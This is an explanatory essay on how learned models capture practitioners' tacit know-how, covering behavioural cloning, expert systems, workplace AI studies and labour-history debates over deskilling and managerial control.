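# Practical know-how in learned models: what is kept, what practitioners lose, and what that means for repair

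## What practical know-how is and how a model comes to hold it

Practical know-how is the ability to do a task well, whether or not the person who has it can explain how. Crane operators, nurses and farmers all have it, and much of it never appears in manuals. For several decades, engineers have trained computer models on records of such people at work so that the models reproduce some of what they do. "Capture" is a convenient word for this training, but it does not imply that the knowledge itself survives. Researchers disagree about what such a model holds, who gains from it, and whether anyone can still repair a system that depends on it.

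A container crane moves heavy boxes between dock and ship on a long rope hung from a trolley. The load swings whenever the trolley speeds up or slows down, and it has to hang almost still before the operator lowers it. Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, described how beginners slow the trolley and wait for the swing to die away, whereas an experienced operator starts the trolley, slows it so that the load overtakes it, then speeds up again and catches the load just above the target. According to researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, a skilled operator can bring a heavy load to a dead stop in two well-timed manoeuvres.

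Operators may not be able to explain how they judge the right moment to act. In 1994 Tanja Urbančič and Ivan Bratko studied volunteers who had learned to drive a realistic crane simulator, and asked them to describe their skill well enough to teach a novice or to write a control program. Bratko (1997) reported in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* that none of the instructions worked in practice, because the operators "did not know exactly what they were doing". One of them advised changing the force on the trolley "a little before" the swing reached its maximum. Most of the skill presumably lies in judging how long before the maximum to make the change.

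In the same study, six volunteers learned with a moving picture of the crane, while six others saw only instrument readings and did not know they were driving a crane. The second group did just as well. Sammut concluded that a mental picture of the machine gave no advantage, although a modest advantage could easily go undetected in groups of six.

### Knowing how, tacit knowledge and metis

Most later writers start from a distinction that the philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), between being able to do something and knowing that something is the case. Ryle was attacking the idea that a person acts intelligently only by first considering some truth and then applying it. Suppose a clever chess player tells a weak one every rule and maxim he can think of. The weak player may memorize them all and still play badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the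 position in front of him. A further maxim about when to use the others would not help, since he would have to know how to apply that one too, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that people show know-how by acting, and extract rules from it afterwards. He also thought that someone can always, in principle, state why a skilled person tends to succeed. The crane example fits this rather well, since the NIST researchers have an equation that predicts when and how hard to move the trolley, and operators stop loads without it.

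Some philosophers reject Ryle's split. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a revival, over roughly the last two decades, of the rival position, intellectualism, which treats know-how as a kind of knowledge of facts. On a simple version, knowing how to swim means knowing of some method that it is a way to swim. In the standard counterexample, an instructor points at a swimmer and truly tells a pupil, "you could swim that way too". The pupil now knows the fact but may still be unable to swim. Many intellectualists reply that the pupil does not yet grasp the fact in a practical form. Carlotta Pavese has compared this form to a computer program, which breaks a task down into steps that the system can already execute. Critics find the notion obscure, or suspect that it assumes the know-how it is supposed to explain. The dispute matters less for the crane than one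 might expect, because both sides can accept that a person may learn true sentences about a task and still be unable to do it.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to the philosophy of science, introduced the term tacit knowledge for what a person uses in acting but cannot fully state. His book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell", as when we recognise a face. *Logic of tacit inference* describes how this works, using the example of someone moving a hand in front of their eyes. The hand's apparent colour, shape and size keep changing, but the viewer combines many clues from the field of vision, the eye muscles and the inner ear, and sees one unchanging hand. Adults do this almost without effort, but only because of early training. A crane operator may combine the angle of the rope and the lurch of the cab in much the same way.

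It is harder to say what "cannot tell" rules out. *Tacit knowledge* (2020) points out that Polanyi himself admitted the difficulty, and that the tacit is usually defined negatively, as whatever a person cannot make explicit, on some suitable understanding of "explicit". The labour economist Michael Piore, in *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, left open whether anyone could ever write such knowledge down. He had watched factories install new equipment. The engineers who designed a machine, or the vendors who sold it, ran it first and gradually handed it over to workers with less formal education. Those workers came to understand it differently, had great trouble putting their understanding into words, and often altered the machine to make it easier to run. Part of what they knew therefore depended on the machine and the colleagues around them, so one person's head may not hold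 all of it.

The tie to a particular setting is central to what the political scientist James C. Scott called metis in *Seeing Like a State*. He used the Greek word for practical know-how that people learn by long practice in one place. Its opposite is techne, which consists of general, written rules that can be taught. *Notes on Seeing Like a State* (2017) describes metis as complex, implicit and specific to one locale, and the rules of techne as simple and applicable across many. A description of metis published by the Schumacher Center for a New Economics adds that it suits situations that are similar but never identical, so it is hard to learn from books. According to *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), Scott had in mind the knowledge of both practitioners and local people, and he argued that grand planning schemes fail when they override it. On the docks, the law of the pendulum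 is techne because it applies in every port, while a feel for how one old crane drags on a cold morning would be metis.

### From records to weights

If operators cannot explain what they do, an engineer can record them doing it. Donald Michie named this method behavioural cloning in 1993, although Donaldson had probably tried it as early as 1964. A program repeatedly logs the situation and the operator's action. On the crane simulator, the situation was described by six numbers: the trolley's position, the rope's angle, the rope's length, and how fast each was changing. The action was two forces, one on the trolley and one on the rope.

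The log usually needs some preparation before training. Sammut and colleagues recorded three people flying 30 simulator flights each, which gave about 90,000 events. People take at least a second to react to something sudden, so the researchers paired each action with the state of the aircraft a little earlier. They had to estimate the delay because nobody could tell exactly what the pilot had reacted to.

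Training then works by prediction and correction. The model receives a recorded situation and outputs an action. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers inside it, which usually start out more or less random, so the first predictions are poor. The training program compares each prediction with what the operator actually did, measures the error and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces it. After many passes through the records the predictions come close to the operator's actions. The early crane and flight projects grew decision trees (branching sets of if-then tests) and had no neural-network weights to adjust, but the aim was the same:

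$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_{\theta}(s_i),\, a_i\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded moments, $s_i$ is the situation at moment $i$, and $a_i$ is the action the expert took in it. The model $\pi_{\theta}$, with weights $\theta$, predicts the action $\pi_{\theta}(s_i)$. The loss $\ell$ measures how far this prediction is from the expert's action. If the operator pushed with a force of 5,500 and the model predicted 6,000, a squared-error loss would be 500², or 250,000. The sum and the factor $1/N$ give the average loss over all the records, and "arg min" means the weights that minimize this average. Those weights are $\theta^{*}$, which training only approximates in practice.

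The formula does not measure whether the load stops swinging. The model scores well by matching the operator's actions, whatever the operator was trying to achieve. The formula also treats the records as an unordered set of moments. Bratko doubted that this was right, because an operator's decision nearly always depends on what has just happened and on a goal that, as he put it, exists only in the operator's brain. Engineers can add recent history to $s_i$, but they can log the goal only if somebody states it or they infer it from the behaviour.

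In reinforcement learning, the model learns by trial and error instead of from an expert. It tries actions, often in a simulator, and receives a reward, such as a high score when the load hangs still over the target and a small penalty for every second that passes. The training program changes the weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. A model trained this way may damp swing very well, but it hasn't captured anyone's know-how. People contribute by writing the simulator and the reward. Engineers also combine the two methods, training the model first by cloning and then improving it with reinforcement learning.

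Fine-tuning a language model on expert judgements is closer to cloning. The model has already learned to predict the next piece of text from a vast body of writing. Engineers then train it further on a much smaller set of cases, each with an expert's verdict, such as patient notes followed by a senior nurse's decision about whom to see first. The situation is now the text so far, the action is the next piece of the nurse's answer, and the loss is large when the model gave that piece a low probability. The nurse need not state a rule, because a few thousand decisions may show a pattern that she could not describe. However, anything she noticed at the bedside but left out of the notes is missing from the training data.

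### What it means that nobody can read the weights

Anyone with access to a model's files can print out its weights, but nobody can read through the printout and point to the rule for catching a swinging load. Such a rule, if the model has one, is normally spread over a great many numbers, each of which also affects other outputs. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, an essay on algorithms as social institutions, argues that machine learning takes in tacit information that older bureaucracies stripped out, and that even the specialists who design such systems are often mystified by how they operate. Researchers can still learn a good deal indirectly, by testing a model on chosen inputs or probing its internal activity.

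The cloning researchers of the 1990s knew about this difficulty and largely avoided it. Sammut left neural networks out of his survey because their results were hard to interpret, and preferred decision trees, which a person can read. One of the flight rules was essentially to pull back on the stick once the aircraft is moving, until the nose is more than four degrees up.

Readable rules do not always explain the skill, though. Bratko had eight students learn to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart, again from instrument readings alone. Two who had succeeded at least once spent about a week trying to write their method as a program, but every version failed, even though control theory offers a one-line solution. One of the two later ran a learning program on recordings of his own control and obtained short, readable formulas that balanced the pole. But they reversed the push about five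 times as often as he did, so Bratko learned little from them about how the student had balanced it.

### Four tests of preservation

A system that captures an expert's know-how can keep it in one respect and lose it in another, so there are four things to check: performance (whether the system does the job as well as the expert did), explanation (whether someone can say why an action was right), teaching (whether a newcomer can learn the skill), and adaptation (whether the skill still works when conditions change).

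The best crane clones performed very well. Some outperformed the person who had trained them, apparently because the learning program discarded that person's slips and inconsistencies. But typically well below half of the clones worked, according to Suc and Bratko (1999) in *Modelling of control skill by qualitative constraints*.

Sammut reported that clones that performed well could not cope with much variation in the starting conditions or with disturbances along the way. Engineers use the term distribution shift when a model meets situations unlike those in its training records. A good pilot in still air rarely strays from the right height, so the records contain few examples of how to get back to it. A clone's own small errors can also carry it into unfamiliar situations. Adding random turbulence to the flight simulator during recording produced more robust clones, because the pilots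 then had to show how they recovered. In *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning*, Suc and Bratko found that it usually helped to learn the path the operator was trying to follow separately from the way the machine responds.

That separation also recovered part of the explanation. Suc and Bratko used a program to search a recording of their fastest operator, a student who let the load swing widely at first and then skilfully removed the swing. The program looked for equations linking the trolley's speed to its position and the angle of the rope, and the researchers then kept only the direction of each relation. The resulting rules were that the trolley should speed up as the rope angle increases and slow down as it decreases, and that it should also gain speed over roughly the first 26 units of a 60-unit journey and lose speed after that. A controller built on the original equations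 finished the task faster than the student had. The recording therefore contained a usable account of the skill, which operators in the earlier study had failed to give, although extracting it took two researchers and a well-understood machine.

Explaining a skill is not always enough to teach it. Crane instructors teach operators to catch a swinging load partly by demonstration. In Industrial Training International's *Learn to Catch the Load in 4 Minutes with VR* (2018), an instructor explains the fundamentals and then demonstrates on a simulator. Bratko expected novices to quickly learn the readable strategy he had recovered for the pole and cart, but he reported no trial with them. A machine can also make teaching seem unnecessary. Hoist Magazine's *Sway away* describes a system that modifies an unskilled operator's commands so that the load does not swing. An operator using it can deliver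 loads safely without ever learning to catch a swinging one.

### Four views of capture

Some people argue that a model can save know-how that would otherwise disappear when its holders retire or die. Critics concerned with the practitioners reply that capturing know-how in a model takes it away from them, because people who no longer do the work lose the skill and stop passing it on. Sceptics about the models think both sides are wrong to assume that a model can have know-how, and argue that it only copies the outward results. A fourth group thinks the decisive question is who has a claim to what the model holds, and in particular what is owed to the workers and communities whose records trained it.

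## The case that models save know-how that would otherwise be lost

When an experienced worker retires, whatever they never wrote down or passed on is usually lost, and nobody may notice for years. In an interview for TechTarget's *CIOs face IT knowledge loss as baby boomers retire*, technology executive Joe Locandro described reviewing a former employer's computer systems and finding that only a few people knew how some of the older ones ran, although a failure would have affected customers or production. The makers of American nuclear warheads had a similar problem when they needed more of a material called Fogbank and few of the people who had made it remained.

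People who defend capturing know-how in models on these grounds think critics compare the model with the wrong alternative. A model may well be worse than an apprentice who has spent ten years beside the veteran, but often there is no such apprentice. Suppose a veteran can trace nine faults in ten, a newcomer four, and a newcomer with a model of the veteran's practice six. The newcomer with the model traces a third fewer faults than the veteran, but two more in every ten than a newcomer working alone. If the veteran is leaving anyway, the fair comparison is with the newcomer working alone.

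Apprentices may be missing because there are fewer mid-career workers. An executive at the software company IFS argues in TechRadar's *Britain's NEET crisis and the factory retirement cliff are the same problem* that British industry is short of people with five to fifteen years' experience, who would normally learn from the veterans and teach the beginners. An investor writing in The Business Times' *Manufacturing’s black art is retiring* relays manufacturers' reports that replacing one veteran can take two or three engineers, with no guarantee of a good result. IFS has software to sell, so its account deserves some caution. But the argument requires only that some workplaces are losing an expert with nobody ready to take over, and some certainly are.

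### Interviewing the expert before he leaves

Companies first tried to capture retiring experts' know-how on a large scale in the 1980s, with expert systems. Durkin, in *Application of Expert Systems in the Sciences*, defines an expert system as a program that captures a human expert's knowledge of a given problem and applies it much as the expert would. It can assist the expert or stand in where expertise is lacking. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed the expert, wrote the answers as if-then rules, tested the rules on past cases, and asked more questions when the results were wrong. *The Rise of the Expert Company* (Feigenbaum, 1988) collects some twenty cases, from American Express to the British National Health Service. At the aircraft maker Northrop, two junior engineers took on the laborious job of turning engineering drawings into manufacturing plans, and one built his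 first expert system at home on an Apple computer.

Campbell Soup's system is the best-known attempt to keep one man's know-how. Aldo Cimino, the company's expert on the sterilisers that cook soup in the can, was retiring after 44 years. Knowledge engineers interviewed him, and by 1985 Campbell had a program that could gauge how long to cook its products. Oravec writes in *Canning Knowledge* that the company reportedly meant the system to replace Cimino and chose it over training skilled apprentices. If so, Campbell could also have kept his know-how by paying him to teach somebody.

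Interviewing experts was the slow part, and developers called it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Experts gave rules that were too vague to program, as the crane operators later did, or left out steps they no longer noticed taking. (*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) proposes having a language model study experts' decisions and put the practice into words for them.) Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observed that most systems built from such rules focused narrowly on one task, and that their builders often failed to specify the limits of the knowledge they had put in. Someone who relied on the rules after the expert had gone would have had little warning that a case fell outside them.

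### What companies record now

Most current programmes combine interviews with records of what experts did. Segye Ilbo's *숙련공의 손길 AI로 데이터화… 명장의 ‘감(感)’ 다 살렸어* (2026) describes one that South Korea's industry ministry is funding at DK, a manufacturer with a metal-pressing line. When a dent appears in a pressed part, the line's master craftsman, Song Gi-dae, also checks the state of the die (the tool that shapes the metal), whether the sheet is sitting properly, and whether the machine sounds or vibrates differently from usual.

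The project team is trying to record that whole chain of judgement. For each defect, it files under one case number the inspection image, video of the work, machine readings, a record of the die used, the master's spoken diagnosis and the result of the repair. Software then links causes, defects and remedies in a searchable network. When a worker asks about a new dent, the assistant looks up similar cases and offers likely causes, earlier repairs and the master's reasons. The master corrects and approves the entries, and the team wants at least 1,500 approved cases. Researchers at the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology will compare the assistant's judgements with the master's. The project started in June 2026 and runs until February 2027, so it has no results yet.

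*Expert Mind* (2026) sets out a similar design for the energy sector, which would record experts in several media, index the material with a language model, and let colleagues question it in conversation. The paper includes a method for evaluating the design but no results. In *Productionising AI knowledge management*, Cooke describes an earlier project for the Norwegian energy company Equinor. Experts from the rigs spent hours in workshops marking up old incident reports so that a language program could learn which passages mattered. Cooke worked for the consultancy that built the program. Locandro recommends much the same approach for IT departments, using service tickets, project records and recorded conversations in which veterans explain why they did things a particular way.

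All of these programmes produce something a worker can search, but their promoters often claim more. The IFS executive writes that a newer engineer "inherits a working version" of a veteran's judgement from the first day on the job, and the investor in The Business Times describes an assistant that traces a sudden drop in a factory's output to its source within minutes. Neither gives a measurement, and the factory story opens with the word "imagine", so both claims can fairly be read as predictions.

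### Bridgewater and Ford

Researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater Associates tested models on six sorting jobs from investors' daily work, such as deciding whether a news article matters to a senior investor. Investors find these decisions easy but struggle to explain them. For example, an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland was irrelevant, while one about his threat of new tariffs on China was highly relevant. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published in June 2026, reports that versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT agreed with the investors only about 50 per cent of the time when the prompt simply stated the task. A smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned on labelled examples agreed 84.7 per cent of the time.

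O'Connor compares those two figures in *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* and adds that better prompts did not work. The researchers' own results are less dramatic. When investors wrote fuller instructions and separated interesting articles from merely relevant ones, the general models' scores rose to the mid-70s, and the best reached 78.2 per cent. The investors could therefore put a good deal of their judgement into words once they worked at it. Fine-tuning added another 6.5 percentage points over the best prompted model, or about 30 per cent fewer mistakes, and took the score past the 80 per cent that investors expected of a system they could trust.

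The experts' labels mattered a great deal. The firm had first bought cheap labels from people without investment expertise, but many of those labels were wrong, so models trained on them did badly. The researchers then trained a model on the cheap labels and sent the investors only the documents where the model and the label disagreed. This took much less of the experts' time than checking every document would have.

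The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* warns that the comparison is not independent, since both companies have an interest in the result. The score also measures agreement with Bridgewater's investors rather than investment performance. The experiment suggests that a model can pick up judgement that experts find hard to state. But the investors were still working there, so the experiment did not test how long that judgement would stay sound after they left and the markets changed.

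Ford's trouble began when it left experts out. Rosenholtz reports in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* that Charles Poon, who runs Ford's vehicle hardware engineering, admitted the company had "mistakenly" expected a high-quality product from artificial intelligence and its existing design requirements. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, the company took on 350 veteran engineers over three years. They hold compulsory weekly design reviews, train younger colleagues and reprogram AI tools that were not working. Only some of them had worked at Ford before, although news reports often call them all rehired. Others came from suppliers, and Ford's statement to Rosenholtz also mentions internal promotions.

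Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in the 2026 JD Power survey of initial quality. It is impossible to tell how much of that rise was due to the veterans, because Ford had also reorganised its engineering and manufacturing teams and installed more than 1,000 inspection cameras across 33 plants. Ford still expected more than $1 billion in warranty and material costs for the year. The case supports the claim that an AI system needs practitioners' know-how and that design documents are a poor substitute. But Ford could recover that know-how only because the people who had it were alive and willing to work. It also used them largely in the old way, by putting them in meetings with younger engineers.

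### What a customer-support tool passed on

The most careful evidence that a model can pass know-how from one worker to another comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small businesses in the United States. A typical chat lasted 40 minutes, and the agent spent most of it working out what was wrong.

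The tool read each chat as it happened and suggested replies that only the agent could see. The agent could use, edit or ignore them. Its makers had fine-tuned GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, on past conversations labelled by outcome, including whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. They also gave extra weight to chats by top performers, hoping the model would pick up their habits. These agents tended to ask more questions before offering a solution, and they knew how to calm an angry customer.

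The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, because only two trainers were available and its budget limited the number of users. Agents on the same team therefore got access at different times, and the researchers could compare those who had the tool with those who did not yet have it. They estimated its effect with this equation:

$$y_{it} = \delta_t + \alpha_i + \beta\,AI_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

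Here $y_{it}$ is the number of problems that agent $i$ solved per hour in month $t$. $AI_{it}$ is 1 if the agent had the tool that month and 0 otherwise. $\delta_t$ removes anything that affected all agents at once, such as tax season, and $\alpha_i$ removes lasting differences between agents. $X_{it}$ accounts for how long the agent had been in the job, $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remaining variation, and $\beta$ is the effect of the tool.

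Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at 0.30 extra problems solved per hour, a 15 per cent gain on an average of just under two. Their 2023 working paper gave the more widely quoted figure of 14 per cent. Most of the gain came from speed, while the share of problems solved and customers' satisfaction hardly changed on average. Managers decided who got the tool first, which could have distorted the result, but the effect on speed was nearly the same when the researchers used the date an agent's team first got access instead of the date the agent personally got it.

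The gains went mainly to less skilled and newer agents. The least skilled fifth solved 36 per cent more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change in that rate and did slightly worse on solving problems and satisfying customers. Agents with less than a month in the job solved 0.7 more problems per hour, and those with more than a year gained nothing. New agents with the tool solved 2.5 problems per hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

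This is roughly the pattern one would expect if the tool was passing top performers' methods to everyone else, since top performers would gain little from advice based on their own work. The researchers also scored how similar agents' chat messages were in meaning, with 1 for identical. The score between the most and least skilled agents rose from 0.55 to 0.61 with the tool, and the less skilled agents changed their writing more. That rise is noticeable, given that an agent's own messages scored only 0.67 from one month to the next. But customers may also have brought different problems, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

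Software failures provided a test of whether agents had learned from the tool. When it occasionally stopped working, for a few minutes or a few hours, agents still finished chats 15 to 25 per cent faster than before they had ever used it. The improvement was small one month after an agent got the tool but clear after three months, and it appeared only among agents who had often followed the tool's suggestions. This looks like learning, because agents who had merely relied on the tool should have slowed down without it.

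However, the failures were rare and the estimates are noisy. Agents appeared to gain even more without the tool than with it, which suggests that the chats during failures may have been somewhat different. The researchers could measure only how long those chats took, not whether the agents solved the problem. The top performers were also still at work, and the AI company kept using their conversations for training, which limits what the study can add to the argument about retirement. It shows know-how spreading among colleagues, but it did not examine what happens to that know-how once its source has gone. The researchers worry that top agents, who increasingly followed the suggestions, may supply fewer original solutions for future versions to learn from.

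Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a similar split in *Generative AI in Action*, a randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. They gave some agents an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Weaker agents benefited most, while the top fifth got worse on both customer ratings and repeat complaints, apparently because the assistant disrupted how they handled several chats at once. On average, customers gave higher ratings but came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before. A newcomer with a good assistant may therefore seem more expert to the customer without solving more problems.

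### Extending expertise to more workers

The economist David Autor sees a benefit in such tools well beyond replacing people who retire. As Ni and colleagues summarise his argument, generative AI can democratise expertise and widen the range of work that middle-skill workers can do. With help on decisions that no written rule covers, a worker with moderate training could take on tasks that now need a specialist.

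Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, illustrate this with two imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance. The first guides "any kid with a screwdriver" through each step and requires no training. The second is for trained mechanics and has learned from a vast number of cases that experienced technicians met in the field. The mechanic uploads photographs and test data, answers questions, and gets advice on what to test next. Mechanics can also use it to work through practice cases, much as pilots use a flight simulator. Both tools could draw on the same captured know-how, but only with the second is there still a person who understands the repair.

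Acemoglu and colleagues also point out that a tool that acts alone has to be almost flawless, while one that advises a competent person can be useful despite its mistakes. The case from retirement therefore depends on somebody competent being left to catch the mistakes. Of their five kinds of technology, they regard only the kind that creates new tasks as unambiguously good for workers. Tools that merely level expertise may make that expertise cheaper, which is one reason some people want practitioners paid for the skill a model captures.

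### An archive or a successor

The main objection is that a company can have a searchable record of its best worker and still have nobody who can do the job. At DK, an assistant may tell a newcomer to check whether the press is vibrating strangely. The newcomer has to know how it normally vibrates, which Song learned over many years beside the machine. Ryle's weak chess player had the same trouble applying his maxims. An archive also helps only people who notice something worth asking about. A trained successor would notice the vibration unprompted, recognise when the old remedy no longer suited a new die, and in time teach somebody else.

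Defenders of capture can accept nearly all of this and still argue that, when a master has no successor, an archive explaining why the master replaced a die is better than nothing. Instructors can also use recorded cases to train newcomers, as the aircraft example suggests, and the support agents who followed the tool's suggestions seem to have learned from them. A model connected to sensors could also raise an alarm without anyone querying it.

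This reply is convincing where the expert is leaving and some competent colleagues remain. It is much weaker where a company has time to train a successor but buys a system instead, as Campbell reportedly did. To settle the question for a particular trade, researchers would have to wait until the expert had gone and then compare newcomers with and without the system. The planned comparison in Gwangju between the assistant's judgements and Song's will show how closely they match, but not how well a new worker can run the press with the assistant's help.

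## The case that capture takes know-how away from practitioners

The assistant at DK could work perfectly and still leave the next master craftsman in a weaker position than Song's. If only Song can trace certain defects, the company has good reason to pay him well and let him do the job his own way. Once the company owns a system that can trace the same defects, the company has less reason to do either. Critics of capture argue that this change takes bargaining power and discretion (the freedom to decide how to do the work) away from practitioners, even when output rises and nobody has forgotten anything. Gains like those in customer support therefore do not answer their objection.

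### Taylor's planning room

The idea goes back to Taylor, an engineer who approved of the transfer. His *Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) describes a factory with 500 to 1,000 workers in twenty or thirty trades, who had learned their methods by word of mouth or by watching others. There might be fifty or a hundred ways of doing each part of a job, and hardly anyone had written them down. Taylor called this knowledge the tradesman's "principal asset or possession", and he admitted that foremen and managers knew far less than the workers combined. He also believed that in nineteen factories out of twenty the workers deliberately worked slowly while pretending to work fast.

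He wanted managers to collect this knowledge, reduce it to rules and formulae, and move the planning of the work into an office. Most workers would then receive written instructions a day ahead, setting out what to do, how to do it and how long to take. Anyone who did the work correctly and on time would earn a bonus of 30 to 100 per cent.

Taylor thought workers would benefit. He also wrote in *The Principles of Scientific Management* that a worker who found a better method would almost inevitably keep it secret to earn more than his colleagues, whereas managers would teach it to everyone. This is close to the modern case for the customer-support tool. In making it, Taylor conceded the critics' main premise, that know-how earns a worker more while others lack it. His best-known example suggests how the gains might be divided. At Bethlehem Steel he had a labourer load 47 tons of iron a day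 instead of 12.5, for $1.85 instead of $1.15. By Taylor's figures, output rose by 276 per cent and pay by 61 per cent, although carrying iron involved little know-how to collect.

Harry Braverman, a Marxist critic of modern industry, attacked Taylor's programme in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). As Qin and Cheon (2026) explain in *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, he started from the fact that an employer buys a worker's time but still has to get work out of it. He argued that the main way to do so was to separate conception from execution. Managers took over the planning that craft workers had done themselves, and workers carried out the plan. Splitting the job into narrow steps also made each worker cheaper to train and easier to replace. Braverman called this deskilling. A job can be deskilled before the person doing it loses any skill, since a machinist may remember the whole trade but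 have no chance to use it.

### From touch to screens

Shoshana Zuboff studied a similar change in American pulp and paper mills for *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). Operators had judged the pulp partly by its feel and smell. After the mills installed computers, the operators sat in control rooms and had to use figures on a screen to work out what was happening to pulp they no longer touched. Much of their old skill was no longer useful. But the screens also gave them information about the whole process, and those who learned to reason from it could make decisions once left to managers. Zuboff found that managers were often reluctant to give up that authority. On her account, the operators' loss of power depended on what managers did with the computers.

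In a passage Horning quotes in *The slovenly wilderness*, James C. Scott denies that metis, or local knowledge, disappeared merely as a by-product of economic progress. He argues that states and large firms also had a motive to replace it with standard formulas. Local knowledge is hard for them to take over because it is spread among many people who act fairly independently, and formulas make people easier to tax and workers easier to discipline. Scott thought efforts to replace it never entirely succeeded, because no form of production can run on formulas alone.

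Motives are hard to prove, however. A planner who overrides farmers' methods may want control, or may sincerely expect a better harvest. Scott himself blamed the ruinous resettlement of Tanzanian villagers largely on the planners' fixed idea of what modern farming should look like. Training a model also changes one step in his argument. If a model can learn from thousands of records of practitioners at work, a firm may be able to take over some local knowledge without first replacing it with simple rules.

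### The machine that copied a machinist

In American machine shops after the Second World War, skilled machinists cut metal parts on lathes and milling machines that they guided by hand. The evidence about motive is better here because engineers had two ways to automate this work, and several later explained why managers preferred one of them.

With record-playback, a machinist made the first part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's motions, and playing back the tape made the machine repeat them. With numerical control, a programmer in an office worked out every movement from the blueprint and put the instructions on tape, so no machinist had to make the part first. In *Forces of Production*, Noble compares record-playback to a player piano that reproduces a pianist's performance, and numerical control to a loom that follows punched cards.

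Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, two young engineers at General Electric in Schenectady, New York, started work on record-playback in 1946 and demonstrated it in 1947. It reproduced recorded movements to within a thousandth of an inch. Peaslee noted that the tape also picked up adjustments a machinist made without thinking, such as allowing for a worn cutting tool. The tape therefore captured some tacit knowledge, but only what the machinist had used to make one part.

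General Electric had just lost a bitter strike by a union led mostly by machinists and toolmakers. Lemuel Boulware, who then took charge of labour relations, reportedly told managers that employees thought they were "in the driver's seat" and that this had to change. Holmes and his colleagues did not tell the union about their project, and they made the recordings themselves.

Hardly anyone wanted to buy the record-playback system. General Electric sold one to the toolmaker Giddings and Lewis, and it soon became a form of numerical control. Meanwhile, the US Air Force was paying the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to develop numerical control. After 1949, with a multimillion-dollar order for numerical control equipment, General Electric stopped promoting record-playback.

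Noble quotes several of its engineers on the reasons. Earl Troup said that record-playback left the machinist in control of cutting speeds and output. He said numerical control gave that power to management, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?" Orrin Livingston, whose idea had made the recording system practical, recalled that managers liked being able to write down what they wanted without arguing. Managers had some reason to expect the two systems to differ in this way. Erik Christenson, a consultant to Britain's Trades Union Congress, surveyed automatic machines in British factories in 1968 and found that machinists had kept control of the work, and their usual pay scale, only where someone on the shop floor programmed the machine by hand or by record-playback.

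### What the episode proves

Record-playback also had ordinary technical faults. It copied any errors in the original and added more during recording and playback. The engineers had not yet managed to play a tape faster than they had recorded it. The Air Force wanted parts too complex for any machinist to cut by hand, so a recording of a machinist could not produce them. General Electric showed the system mainly to toolmakers, who had little wish to make their own designs obsolete, and the small workshops that might have wanted it never heard of it.

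Noble reports all of this, but he replies that more development could have fixed several of the faults, and that machinists could handle more than 90 per cent of metalworking jobs anyway. Numerical control also had serious problems. When MIT compared costs in the mid-1950s, numerical control was more expensive than conventional machining for the great majority of the jobs it examined, mainly because programming took so long. The final report still called numerical control competitive.

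*David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in *Technology and Culture*, records that most academic reviews of the book were favourable, but that the labour historian David Brody attacked it as dogmatic even though he shared Noble's interest in workers' control. Brody objected, among other things, that the military and private industry had wanted different things. Another historian, Merritt Roe Smith, praised the research but thought Noble had neglected chronology and economic explanations.

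Brody's complaint is serious because the Air Force's money and need for complex parts might have been enough to establish numerical control even if no manager had cared about unions. Figures in a letter to The New York Review of Books also suggest that numerical control later spread well beyond military suppliers. In 1983, plants with more than 100 employees had 60 per cent of all American machine tools and 60 per cent of the numerically controlled ones, so numerical control was about as common among smaller plants' tools as among larger plants'. The engineers' recollections are good evidence that managers wanted control and saw numerical control as a way to get it, but much weaker evidence that record-playback would otherwise have prevailed.

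The history is also awkward for critics of capture, because record-playback was the method that captured know-how. Managers rejected it partly because it kept them dependent on machinists, who would have had to record a new tape for every new part. Its promoters did hope to employ fewer machinists, and Holmes's boss called it a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", but those few would have kept some control over production. A trained model could reduce that control, because it can produce an action for a case nobody has recorded, at least when the case resembles earlier ones.

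### The Codifier's Curse

A company still needs experts to check a model's output and correct its mistakes. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this need gradually uses itself up, and call the problem the Codifier's Curse. Each correction is also a labelled example that the company can use to train the next version. Bridgewater's investors supplied such examples when they checked disputed labels. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, the stock of knowledge available for automation grows like this:

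$$\dot{K}_{total} = \delta(A + K_{IP})(T_{nm} + T_m)_{R\&D} + \beta T_{nm}$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which that stock grows. The first term on the right is deliberate research, in which people build on public knowledge $A$ and companies' private knowledge $K_{IP}$, with productivity $\delta$. $T_m$ is time spent on tasks that existing measures cover, and $T_{nm}$ is time spent on tasks they don't cover, such as judging whether an unusual answer is right.

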